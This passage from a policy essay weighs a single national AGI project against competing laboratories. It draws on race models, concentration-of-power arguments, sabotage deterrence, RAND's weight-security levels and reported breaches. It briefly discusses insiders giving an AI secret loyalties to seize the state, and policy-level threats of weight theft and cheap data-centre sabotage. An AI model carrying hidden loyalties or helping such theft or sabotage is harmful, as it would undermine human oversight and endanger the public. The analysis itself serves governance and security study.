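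This advantage comes from extra money, which Congress could also give to competing companies. Merging the companies lets one team use all their chips, but it creates no new ones. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing laboratories, assumes that a laboratory needs four times as much computing power to double its research speed. On that assumption, a merger of three equal companies would work about 1.7 times as fast as each had alone, so it would do in about seven months what had taken each a year.

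Researchers in the merged project could also share methods that their companies now hide from one another. This might help more than the chips, since Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with models that used fewer than 10^26 operations.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine what could cancel these gains. A centralised project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams might mean fewer new ideas. In the example of three merged companies, the gain disappears if these effects slow research by 42%. Aschenbrenner's own history of the Manhattan Project includes examples of government delay. Enrico Fermi waited months for his first $6,000 of federal money, and Leo Szilard, another physicist, believed that official sluggishness had delayed the project by at least a year.

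China might also centralise in response, and Hadshar and Davidson point out that the American lead could then stay the same or even shrink. If research in both countries became 1.7 times as fast, China would need less time to catch up with the American models, so an eight-month lead would fall to less than five months and a three-month lead to less than two. If China's chips are spread among more companies than America's, it might also gain more from a merger. On Gan's assumption, combining five equal developers would make research about 2.2 times as fast.

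If China did not keep up, speeding up could make the United States safer. Hadshar and Davidson explain that a country with a longer lead can slow down later, when AI becomes most dangerous, without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner relies on the same idea. But a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down, even with a longer lead.

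### Competition between developers and the risk of disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why competition can be dangerous. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions. When µ is large, a team's capability affects its chance of winning more than its safety level does.

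A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival winning. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

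The model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ and e are both 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team can then see when cutting corners would help it win. If every capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its advantage over the second team allows. With e equal to 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. This part of the model supports the view that a longer lead makes the leader safer.

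If three American developers merged and one Chinese rival remained, the number of teams would fall from four to two. If no team knows its own or any other team's capabilities, and µ and e are both 1, the risk falls from 75% to 50%. But if e was 0.5 before the merger and creating a national project doubled it, the risk is 50% both before and after. The model also assumes equal enmity between all teams. If American companies mind each other's success less than China's, the merger ends only the milder rivalries.

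Adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team cuts corners but rarely wins against many others. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The model also understates the risk from a lone developer. It assumes that a developer can always achieve complete safety by working more slowly, so one with no rivals would take full precautions and face no risk. A real AGI developer could not count on complete safety being achievable.

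Even careful developers can make a race dangerous, because they will disagree about what is safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41% with five developers and 19% with two. A merger lowers this risk, though it also removes outside experts who might have noticed the mistake.

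Gan's model adds time by covering a "takeoff" period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. But each laboratory considers only part of the danger it creates, and a laboratory that waits may lose the commercial prize.

| Arrangement in Gan's model | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
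|---|---|---|
| Four or five competing laboratories | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three competing laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
| Two competing laboratories | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common speed rule, delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Common speed rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between the rows matter more than the percentages. A common speed rule reduces risk much more than a merger of three laboratories into two. By Gan's formulas, a lone laboratory would choose the same slow pace as several laboratories under the common rule, so the government could reduce risk as much by regulating the laboratories' speed as by merging them into one.

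However, Gan leaves out foreign competitors. The best common rule would delay the end of the takeoff by 51 months, while most estimates put the American lead at three to eight months. Even the version with a 12-month limit would probably use up the whole lead, unless China slowed down too.

Hadshar and Davidson likewise think that regulation could limit a race between American companies. They add that competition can improve safety, because companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and try to win customers who want reliable products. They therefore expect a merger to reduce racing within the United States, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside a single project might also race one another.

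A longer American lead could make China less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and they reacted to what their opponent had just done. People in an experiment are a poor stand-in for governments, but the result suggests a danger that Armstrong and colleagues leave out, because in their model a reckless team that loses does no harm. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any laboratory harms them all, so a desperate second-placed country would be a serious danger.

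### Who would control the project

Hadshar and Davidson object to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any one company has now, and no rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. Without competition, it would have less reason to sell its best systems, so businesses and the public would have less access to advanced AI. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. A small group inside the project might find it easier to give the AI secret loyalties and use it to seize control of the state.

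Aschenbrenner also fears a coup, but by the head of a private company. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse unlawful orders have restrained the American government for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test. He compares AGI to nuclear weapons, which the country does not keep in check by giving private companies their own arsenals.

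The comparison with nuclear weapons leaves out how much the old restraints depend on people. A president who wanted to misuse the army would need thousands of soldiers to cooperate. Aschenbrenner himself warns that a chief executive might not need employees' cooperation for a coup once AI had automated most of their work. The same would be true of a government project. Formal oversight can also fail. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death.

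A well-designed project could have built-in checks on its power. For example, many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be weaker than competition, because a powerful project could ignore them, perhaps without consequences. Competition is harder to ignore because a company that stops selling good products loses customers to its rivals.

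They call their analysis a rough research note, and they conclude most firmly that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they describe this as very uncertain. They could be wrong if only a single project could protect its model weights well enough, if regulation failed to restrain competing companies, or if China proved unable to speed up. They also put the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the probability is much higher might accept more concentrated power to reduce racing.

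Hadshar and Davidson also reject the claim that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer developers, but the market can support two as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop. To stop one company from getting too far ahead, the government could make it sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If methods improve sixfold a year and computing power grows fourfold, rivals would get those weights about nine months late. Most estimates put China less than nine months behind the US, so it would probably learn little from the weights even if they leaked.

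### Whether a project would provoke rivals

Some of the strongest criticism starts from Aschenbrenner's own assumptions. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their survival first. They argue that the assumptions meant to justify a race also make it extremely dangerous.

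A decisive advantage would have to include the ability to defeat a nuclear power's deterrent, so China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. Either might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against American data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, because afterwards it would have no defence. An attack would risk a wider war, but a state that expected to lose its security permanently might think the risk worth taking.

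Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, the United States might keep the project secret, or rivals might think they could still win. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed, and a project that needed enormous data centres would be hard to hide. The third requires a close race. A longer lead gives a project more time for safety but also increases rivals' incentive to attack.

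A state that avoided war might still lose control of a hastily built system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would rather all hold back than all race, provided each can check what the others are doing.

They think such checks are feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. This was easier to believe in 2024 than in 2026, when companies trained frontier models for the general public with amounts of computing power that one large Chinese data centre could supply in about five weeks. Inspectors could still find a trillion-dollar project, but perhaps not a smaller one that used better methods.

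In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring states from trying to dominate through AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would expect its rivals to disable such a project, first through covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, by attacking data centres. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI because it would invite such attacks.

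The comparison with nuclear deterrence has serious weaknesses. A state can see that missiles have hit it before it retaliates, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeded, using uncertain intelligence about how close it was. The state might start a war over an ordinary commercial data centre if it acted too early, or achieve nothing if it acted too late. Sabotage also leaves researchers' knowledge and hidden copies of the weights intact, so the attacker might have to strike repeatedly. Rivals would need to agree on which activities would trigger an attack, which might be as difficult as agreeing on limits to AI development.

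Aschenbrenner recognises that the project would need protection against sabotage and attack. He also wants the United States to offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to use superintelligence against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. His model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. A rival would have to trust the American promise after the United States had gained the power to break it, so the offer would be more convincing if it included inspections from the start.

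All these arguments about war are weaker if AGI's benefits arrive gradually. Other states would then have time to catch up and little reason to race at any cost or to attack. Beijing's reluctance to let in American chips suggests that Chinese leaders expect a long contest, though an American crash programme might change their minds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* that one country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race.

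### Alternatives to a single project

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a fellow at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, propose modelling a national effort on the Apollo programme rather than the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single weapon, whereas Apollo was public and civilian, and produced technology with many uses. They think that AGI will be more like a general-purpose technology than a "wonder weapon", and that the country that applies it best will therefore gain the most.

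Their programme would therefore pay for much more than training frontier models. It would help small businesses adopt AI, as agricultural extension offices once helped farmers adopt new methods. It would also fund safety research, shared data, energy production and technical approaches that companies neglect. Chessen and Martell warn that secrecy could turn the public against AI. They compare this with nuclear power, which lost public trust partly because people associated it with weapons, although it caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. They also doubt that the United States would win a contest of giant construction projects, because China has been adding electricity generation five times as fast.

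An Apollo-style programme would leave several developers in place, so it would avoid most of the concentration of power but do little to stop them from racing. It might provoke China less than a secret military project would, though Apollo was part of a contest with the Soviet Union. A public programme would also share many of its results with China, which matters less if Chessen and Martell are right that the main advantage comes from using AI well.

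Bostrom proposes to make rivals part-owners of the companies building AGI. Under "open global investment", one or more private companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. In one version, a single foreign country could own up to 20% of the leading company. The company might sell shares with extra votes only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. The American government could still block unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares.

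A foreign government with a large stake in an American company's success would have less reason to sabotage the company or start a risky rival project. Ownership would also be less unequal than under nationalisation. Bostrom measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when a few people own everything. If all Americans owned equal shares of a national project and nobody else owned any, the global coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for company shares today.

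The plan depends on foreign shareholders believing the American promise. The company's researchers and main data centres would probably be in the United States, and the US government would have the strongest motive to seize it just as AGI was about to arrive. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad to make seizure harder, but that would also give foreign spies more sites to attack. Congress might also refuse to let the Chinese government own a fifth of the leading AI company after spending years trying to keep advanced chips out of China.

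Instead of nationalising AI developers, the government could buy minority stakes in several of them, which might give it board seats, a share of the profits and early warning of dangerous work. The Chinese state already owns shares in AI companies that still compete with one another. But a government that profited from the companies might regulate them less strictly. Even full nationalisation would not create a single project unless the government also merged the companies.

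Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise in which a central project does only the initial training and safety testing of models. It would then share models slightly behind its best with several private companies, which could adapt and sell them. This would end the race to train the largest model while keeping competition for customers, but one organisation would still have the best model.

### How far policy has gone

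The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the nearest thing to an official Manhattan Project for AI. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI to make discoveries faster. It does not make AGI the goal or merge the companies that build frontier models.

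On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Gan describes it as a promise of four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, extra safety work does less good without a speed limit, because laboratories respond by racing faster. Raising the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. If a common speed rule is added, the risk falls to 4%.

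On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It coordinates federal policy and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The task force will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations. Trump did not assign it to build models.

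Nationalisation also became a more serious possibility in 2026. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, and AI companies began to consider that they might lose their independence. A single project would go much further than compelling one company to supply the armed forces, since it would also require control over most of the country's AI chips. In early December 2026, competing private companies were still building America's frontier models.

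## Theft, sabotage and outages at AI laboratories and data centres

Supporters of a single American AGI project expect the government to guard models better than private companies do. Critics object that the project would be a single point of failure. Their argument comes from computer security, where specialists have debated it for more than twenty years.

### From Windows to AI laboratories

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that a society whose computers nearly all run the same operating system could lose most of them in a single attack. Microsoft Windows then had about 94% of the American consumer market.

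They described two kinds of attack that could threaten a whole society. An attacker might hit a unique and indispensable target, such as the computers that control air traffic. Or an attack might spread between machines that share the same flaws, as the Slammer worm had just done. Spare machines protect against random faults, but they are useless if the same attack can disable them too. Protecting against shared flaws requires different kinds of machine, just as a farmer needs several crops to avoid losing everything to one blight.

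Part of Geer and colleagues' reasoning favours centralising. They thought that a society could protect its unique targets by concentrating trained people around them, and that advanced countries had largely done so. They worried more about the millions of ordinary computers whose owners knew little about security. An AGI project would be a unique target with expert guards, so the paper gives critics of such a project only limited support.

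A single supplier can diversify its own systems, even without a competitor. In 2006 Microsoft announced that it would scramble parts of the code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to worms, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). An AGI project could similarly use different hardware and software at different sites, though this would cost money and slow its engineers down.

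The July 2024 outage at customers of the security company CrowdStrike showed how much damage a shared component can do without any attacker. CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but some organisations needed days to recover because staff had to repair machines by hand.

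Computers at separate airlines failed on the same morning because the airlines had bought the same faulty security product. Five AI laboratories could fail together for the same reason. A government that ordered every laboratory to install the same protective software might therefore create a new shared weakness.

Sitaraman (2020), in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, quotes Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary, who said that relying on one company as a national champion meant "artificially concentrating vulnerability in a single point". Sitaraman also argues that China can put pressure on a few giants that depend on Chinese sales more easily than on many smaller companies, some of which would stay out of China. The paper adds that competition produces more innovation than protection does, and gives the example of the 1980s, when Japan backed its electronics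 champions while the American government spent years on an antitrust case against IBM, which left room for Microsoft and Apple to grow.

The argument about Chinese pressure does not apply well to today's AI developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. It applies better to Nvidia, which lobbied for months for permission to sell its H200 chips there.

Other analysts see size as a strength. ITIF's *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security* (2025) argues that breaking up the five largest American technology companies would splinter their research, on which they spend over $150 billion a year, more than any country except the United States and China. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) also said that the companies contribute directly to military and intelligence work and that their scale can be an asset, although it saw risks in leaving them intact. Sitaraman replies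 that public research money could make up for smaller corporate budgets. That would be expensive at the AI frontier, where a company needs enormous data centres to compete, so a country can probably support five frontier laboratories but not fifty.

### One project compared with five laboratories

Suppose a country has five frontier laboratories and each faces a 10% chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all five avoid theft is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance of at least one theft is 41%. Suppose each also faces an independent 10% chance that an attack or accident will disable it. The chance that all five are disabled in the same year is 0.1^5, or 0.001%.

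A single project with the same 10% annual risks is about a quarter as likely to suffer a theft in a given year as a group of five laboratories, but 10,000 times as likely to leave the country without a working laboratory. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft is 41% with one project and 93% with five laboratories.

These results depend on simple assumptions, and changing them makes a large difference.

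| Assumptions, for one year | Theft: one project | Theft: at least one of five | Total loss: one project | Total loss: all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 10% risks | 10% | 41% | 10% | 0.001% |
| A shared supplier causes a fifth of the risk | 10% | 36% | 10% | 2% |
| Stronger attacks double the single project's risk | 20% | 41% | 20% | 0.001% |
| The single project keeps full copies at two independent sites | 19% | 41% | 1% | 0.001% |

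The second row shows the risks if there is a 2% yearly chance that a failure at a shared supplier affects all five laboratories at once, with each laboratory's total risk still 10%. Losing all five becomes 2,000 times as likely as before. The chance of at least one theft falls slightly, because thefts tend to happen together. Total loss is still less likely with five laboratories than with one project, but by a factor of five instead of 10,000.

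A single project would probably attract stronger attacks. If five laboratories each had an independent 10% risk of theft, the chance of a theft from at least one of them would be about 41%. A theft from a single project would still be less likely than this if stronger attacks doubled its risk to 20%, and would become more likely only if its risk rose above 41%.

That comparison treats every laboratory's weights as equally valuable, but thieves gain little from a model that is behind their own. Suppose a foreign rival is three months behind the leading American laboratory, and four other American laboratories are one, two, four and six months behind the leader. Theft from the leader shortens the country's lead by three months, theft from the second laboratory by two, theft from the third by one, and theft from the last two not at all. If each laboratory has a 10% annual risk of theft, the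 expected loss is 0.56 months a year (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 + 0.9² × 0.1 × 1). For a single project with the same lead and the same risk, it is 0.3 months.

On this measure, five laboratories lose about twice as much to theft as one project, not four times as much. If the single project attracted attacks that doubled its risk, the expected losses would be almost equal. The same reasoning does not apply to thefts by criminals or terrorists, because even a model six months behind the frontier may be dangerous in their hands.

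A government that centralises AI development in one organisation can still choose how many copies of the model weights to keep. A project with full copies of its weights and enough chips at two sites could survive the loss of either, which would avoid much of the risk of total loss. But the second site would give thieves another target, so the project would lose part of its advantage against theft.

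The damage from a theft also lasts longer than the damage from an outage, because nobody can take back stolen weights. After an outage, a laboratory can repair its data centre, and the country can use the other laboratories' models in the meantime.

### What determines the risk to each laboratory

Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, explain why a merger would change the 10% figure itself. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and probably access to the government's best protection. But some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could be more exposed than the companies it replaced. Attackers might also start earlier, before the defences were complete.

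One analysis concludes that centralising would do more to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have more reason to mount one. Centralising could therefore reduce the spread of dangerous models among criminals without doing much to protect the American lead.

The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies. If a security standard cut each laboratory's yearly risk of theft from 10% to 2%, the chance of at least one theft among five laboratories in a year would be 9.6%, slightly below the 10% risk for a single project without the standard. A single project that met the standard would have a risk of only 2%, but it would still have the disadvantage of being the country's only laboratory.

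### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) set out the most widely used scale of security levels (SLs) for protecting model weights from theft. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of frontier AI companies. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could use each, and worked out what defences would stop each kind of attacker. A laboratory reaches a given SL only if it also meets all the lower ones.

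| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Multifactor login, limits on who can open sensitive files |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professional hackers | Weights only on company servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Very restricted access to weights, two independent layers of security |
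| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage for weights, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

The number of layers rises because RAND assumes state hackers know of flaws that nobody else has found. Each level also needs every kind of protection, since strong encryption does not help against a bribed employee.

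RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The hardest part is securing a model while serving customers, because a model that millions of people use has to run on machines that communicate with the internet, whereas stored weights can be disconnected from the outside world. A secret project without customers could isolate its models more completely, as could a private company with its most dangerous model if it were willing to give up the revenue.

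The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to give at most a few dozen people access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND's SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed estimates, and a laboratory that met every requirement might still have its weights stolen.

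### How well the laboratories were protected in 2025 and 2026

No public audit ranks the laboratories on RAND's scale, but the available evidence suggests that the best of them were near SL3 in 2025. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* described defences against criminal groups and most insiders, but excluded the most sophisticated attackers from their scope. Anthropic's protections were therefore close to SL3 and below SL4.

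Harris and Harris (2025) gave a more pessimistic assessment in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. One expert who often worked with the laboratories thought that the next generation of models might already need SL4 protection, which would take at least 18 months to two years to build. SL5 would almost certainly require entirely new data centres. A former cyber operator said that existing computing clusters were "not even close to being close" to that level.

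By May 2026 specialists had produced only a first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets requirements for AI data centres. If reaching SL5 requires new buildings, it is very unlikely that any laboratory had reached it by then.

A merger could bring the country's researchers and weights together within months, but constructing secure buildings for them would take much longer. If a new project faced a 30% yearly risk of theft for its first two years and 2% afterwards, its chance of at least one theft within five years would be 54%, compared with 41% for a single laboratory whose yearly risk stayed at 10%. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a central project without enough caution and security could do more harm than the existing arrangement, and wants the project to have a plan ready in case its weights are stolen.

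Harris and Harris say that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory, and they recommend assuming that the Chinese government knows all the laboratories' current technical secrets. Laboratory insiders told them that foreign states regularly stole leading models' weights. One researcher described a running joke that the company was the leading Chinese AI laboratory because China was probably spying on everything it did. A former OpenAI researcher said that managers had left serious security flaws unfixed for months after staff reported them.

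Almost all of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and the published version omits many details. Former insiders who left over security may also give a darker picture than people who stayed. Their testimony is good evidence of poor security habits but weak evidence that anyone regularly stole weights. If Chinese companies had regularly obtained the best American weights, they would have had less reason to copy the models' answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

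Harris and Harris cite the case of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. RAND, citing reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, says the weights of at least one leading model, and arguably two, have leaked irreversibly. Both companies had shared the weights with outsiders before the leaks, so foreign spies are not the only threat.

Harris and Harris also point out that Chinese intelligence agencies spy on American companies while American agencies do not, so China may sometimes know more about a laboratory's progress than the US government does. Compulsory disclosure to the government would reduce that problem without a merger, as would the regular warnings about foreign threats that Harris and Harris want officials to give the laboratories.

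In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through another company's software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed Cathedral's researchers had reached some data in its sales, human resources and IT systems.

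The data included meeting notes, salary details, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access that day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for outside security testers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

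The separation between Anthropic's business systems and its models appears to have held, as it should under RAND's layers. But Cathedral is a start-up, not an intelligence agency, and the agents needed little time. The use of another company's software also fits the second row of the table above, since many organisations may depend on the same supplier.

On 9 October authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly hidden a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, the engineer was trying to record executives' conversations, which security measures for model weights would not have protected.

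### Klaus Fuchs and the secrets people carry

The Manhattan Project leaked badly despite its secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, joined the Los Alamos bomb laboratory in 1944 as part of a British team. He gave Soviet intelligence a detailed account of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Fuchs did not confess until January 1950.

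Los Alamos had guards, censored mail and a remote site, but none of this stopped Klaus Fuchs, a trusted scientist, from describing the work to a courier. American officials had relied on British vetting of Fuchs. Excluding foreigners would not have prevented all the leaks, because Theodore Hall, an American physicist at the laboratory, also passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

AI laboratories have similar secrets called algorithmic insights, the methods and practical knowledge that make models better. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A short conversation can be enough to pass one on. Some of the Anthropic data that Cathedral reached, such as meeting notes and internal messages, could have contained insights, though there is no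 public evidence that it did.

Researchers told Harris and Harris that some single insights could make training ten times as efficient and would take ten minutes to explain. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a tenfold gain equals about 15 months of progress. This is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China, so either such insights are rare or Chinese laboratories have already discovered or stolen most of them.

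Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of protection for insights, matching RAND's levels for model weights. They mainly recommend compartmentalisation, so that each person learns only what their work requires. The highest levels would involve isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

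A merged project would have to choose between separating researchers into compartments, which limits what one spy can learn, and letting them share methods freely, which is one of the main advantages of merging. At Los Alamos, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, let scientists discuss problems across groups because this sped up the work, but it also helped the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs learn more. Competing companies already act as rough compartments, since a spy at one does not automatically learn the others' methods. A merger would remove those barriers, and rebuilding them inside the project would give up much of the gain in speed.

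A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at American frontier laboratories were born abroad. Vetting that excluded large numbers of them could slow research enough to outweigh the benefit of preventing thefts. Harris and Harris want a faster, more thorough clearance process and a way to admit foreign researchers after checks.

### Data centres as targets

An attacker who cannot steal a model may be able to stop others from using or improving it. In November 2024 Harris and Harris visited a large AI data centre with former special forces operators. The operators concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility. The site's head of security expected repairs to take at least six months, perhaps a year, partly because manufacturers of essential equipment had years-long backlogs.

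This estimate comes from one visit, and nobody tested it with a real attack. Harris and Harris also say that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack. But the attack costs so little compared with the value of the target that the estimate would be alarming even if it were wrong by a factor of 100. The low cost also suggests that deterrence by sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would be easier to carry out than to limit, since criminals and small groups could afford the same attack.

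Harris and Harris do not think any data centre can be impregnable. They want protection good enough that the victim can identify the attacker and credibly threaten to retaliate. That threat would help deter governments, but would do much less to deter a group with no territory or assets to lose.

In March 2026, days after the American and Israeli war on Iran began, Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another site in Bahrain. Cloud companies spread their services over several buildings so that the services keep running if one building fails, but losing two in the same country disrupted them. These were general cloud facilities, so the strikes did not show what would happen to an AI laboratory that lost its main training site.

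The largest AI sites have no close substitute. Going by Cottier and Bye's estimates, SpaceX's Colossus 2 has computing power equal to well over a million H100 chips. Replacing that many chips would have taken more than a tenth of a year's worldwide output at the rate Harris and Harris give for late 2024. Separate companies tend to build separate sites, but a single project could also spread its chips across the country, and competing companies could put their chips in one place.

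*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post, warns that this kind of concentration invites extortion as well as attack. It also acknowledges that many independent AI projects could give more people the means to launch devastating attacks. The restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models also raise the choice between limiting access and strengthening society's defences.

### Dependence on Taiwan

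Having several American laboratories provides little protection against problems with Taiwanese hardware, because they all depend on it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Another Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the small controllers that monitor servers' temperature and power, according to Harris and Harris. A serious flaw in such a component could affect every laboratory at once.

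To make a chip, a factory prints circuits onto silicon, and a packaging plant then joins the pieces to memory and other parts. Harris and Harris calculated in 2025 that TSMC's Arizona factory could print enough silicon for 11.5 million H100s a year if it made nothing else, although it was mostly making iPhone chips. TSMC could package about 11 million H100s a year, but almost all of that capacity was in Taiwan. A packaging plant due to open in Arizona in 2028 would add only about a tenth of the capacity TSMC planned to have by then. Intel could package perhaps 3.5 million a year, with much of that capacity in North America. Losing Taiwan would therefore cause a severe shortage but would not end production.

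Existing chips would keep working after an invasion or blockade. American laboratories could continue to train and run models, but they would struggle to expand or replace broken equipment. The longer the contest with China lasts, the more this would matter. If AGI were only a few months away, the chips already in the United States might be enough.

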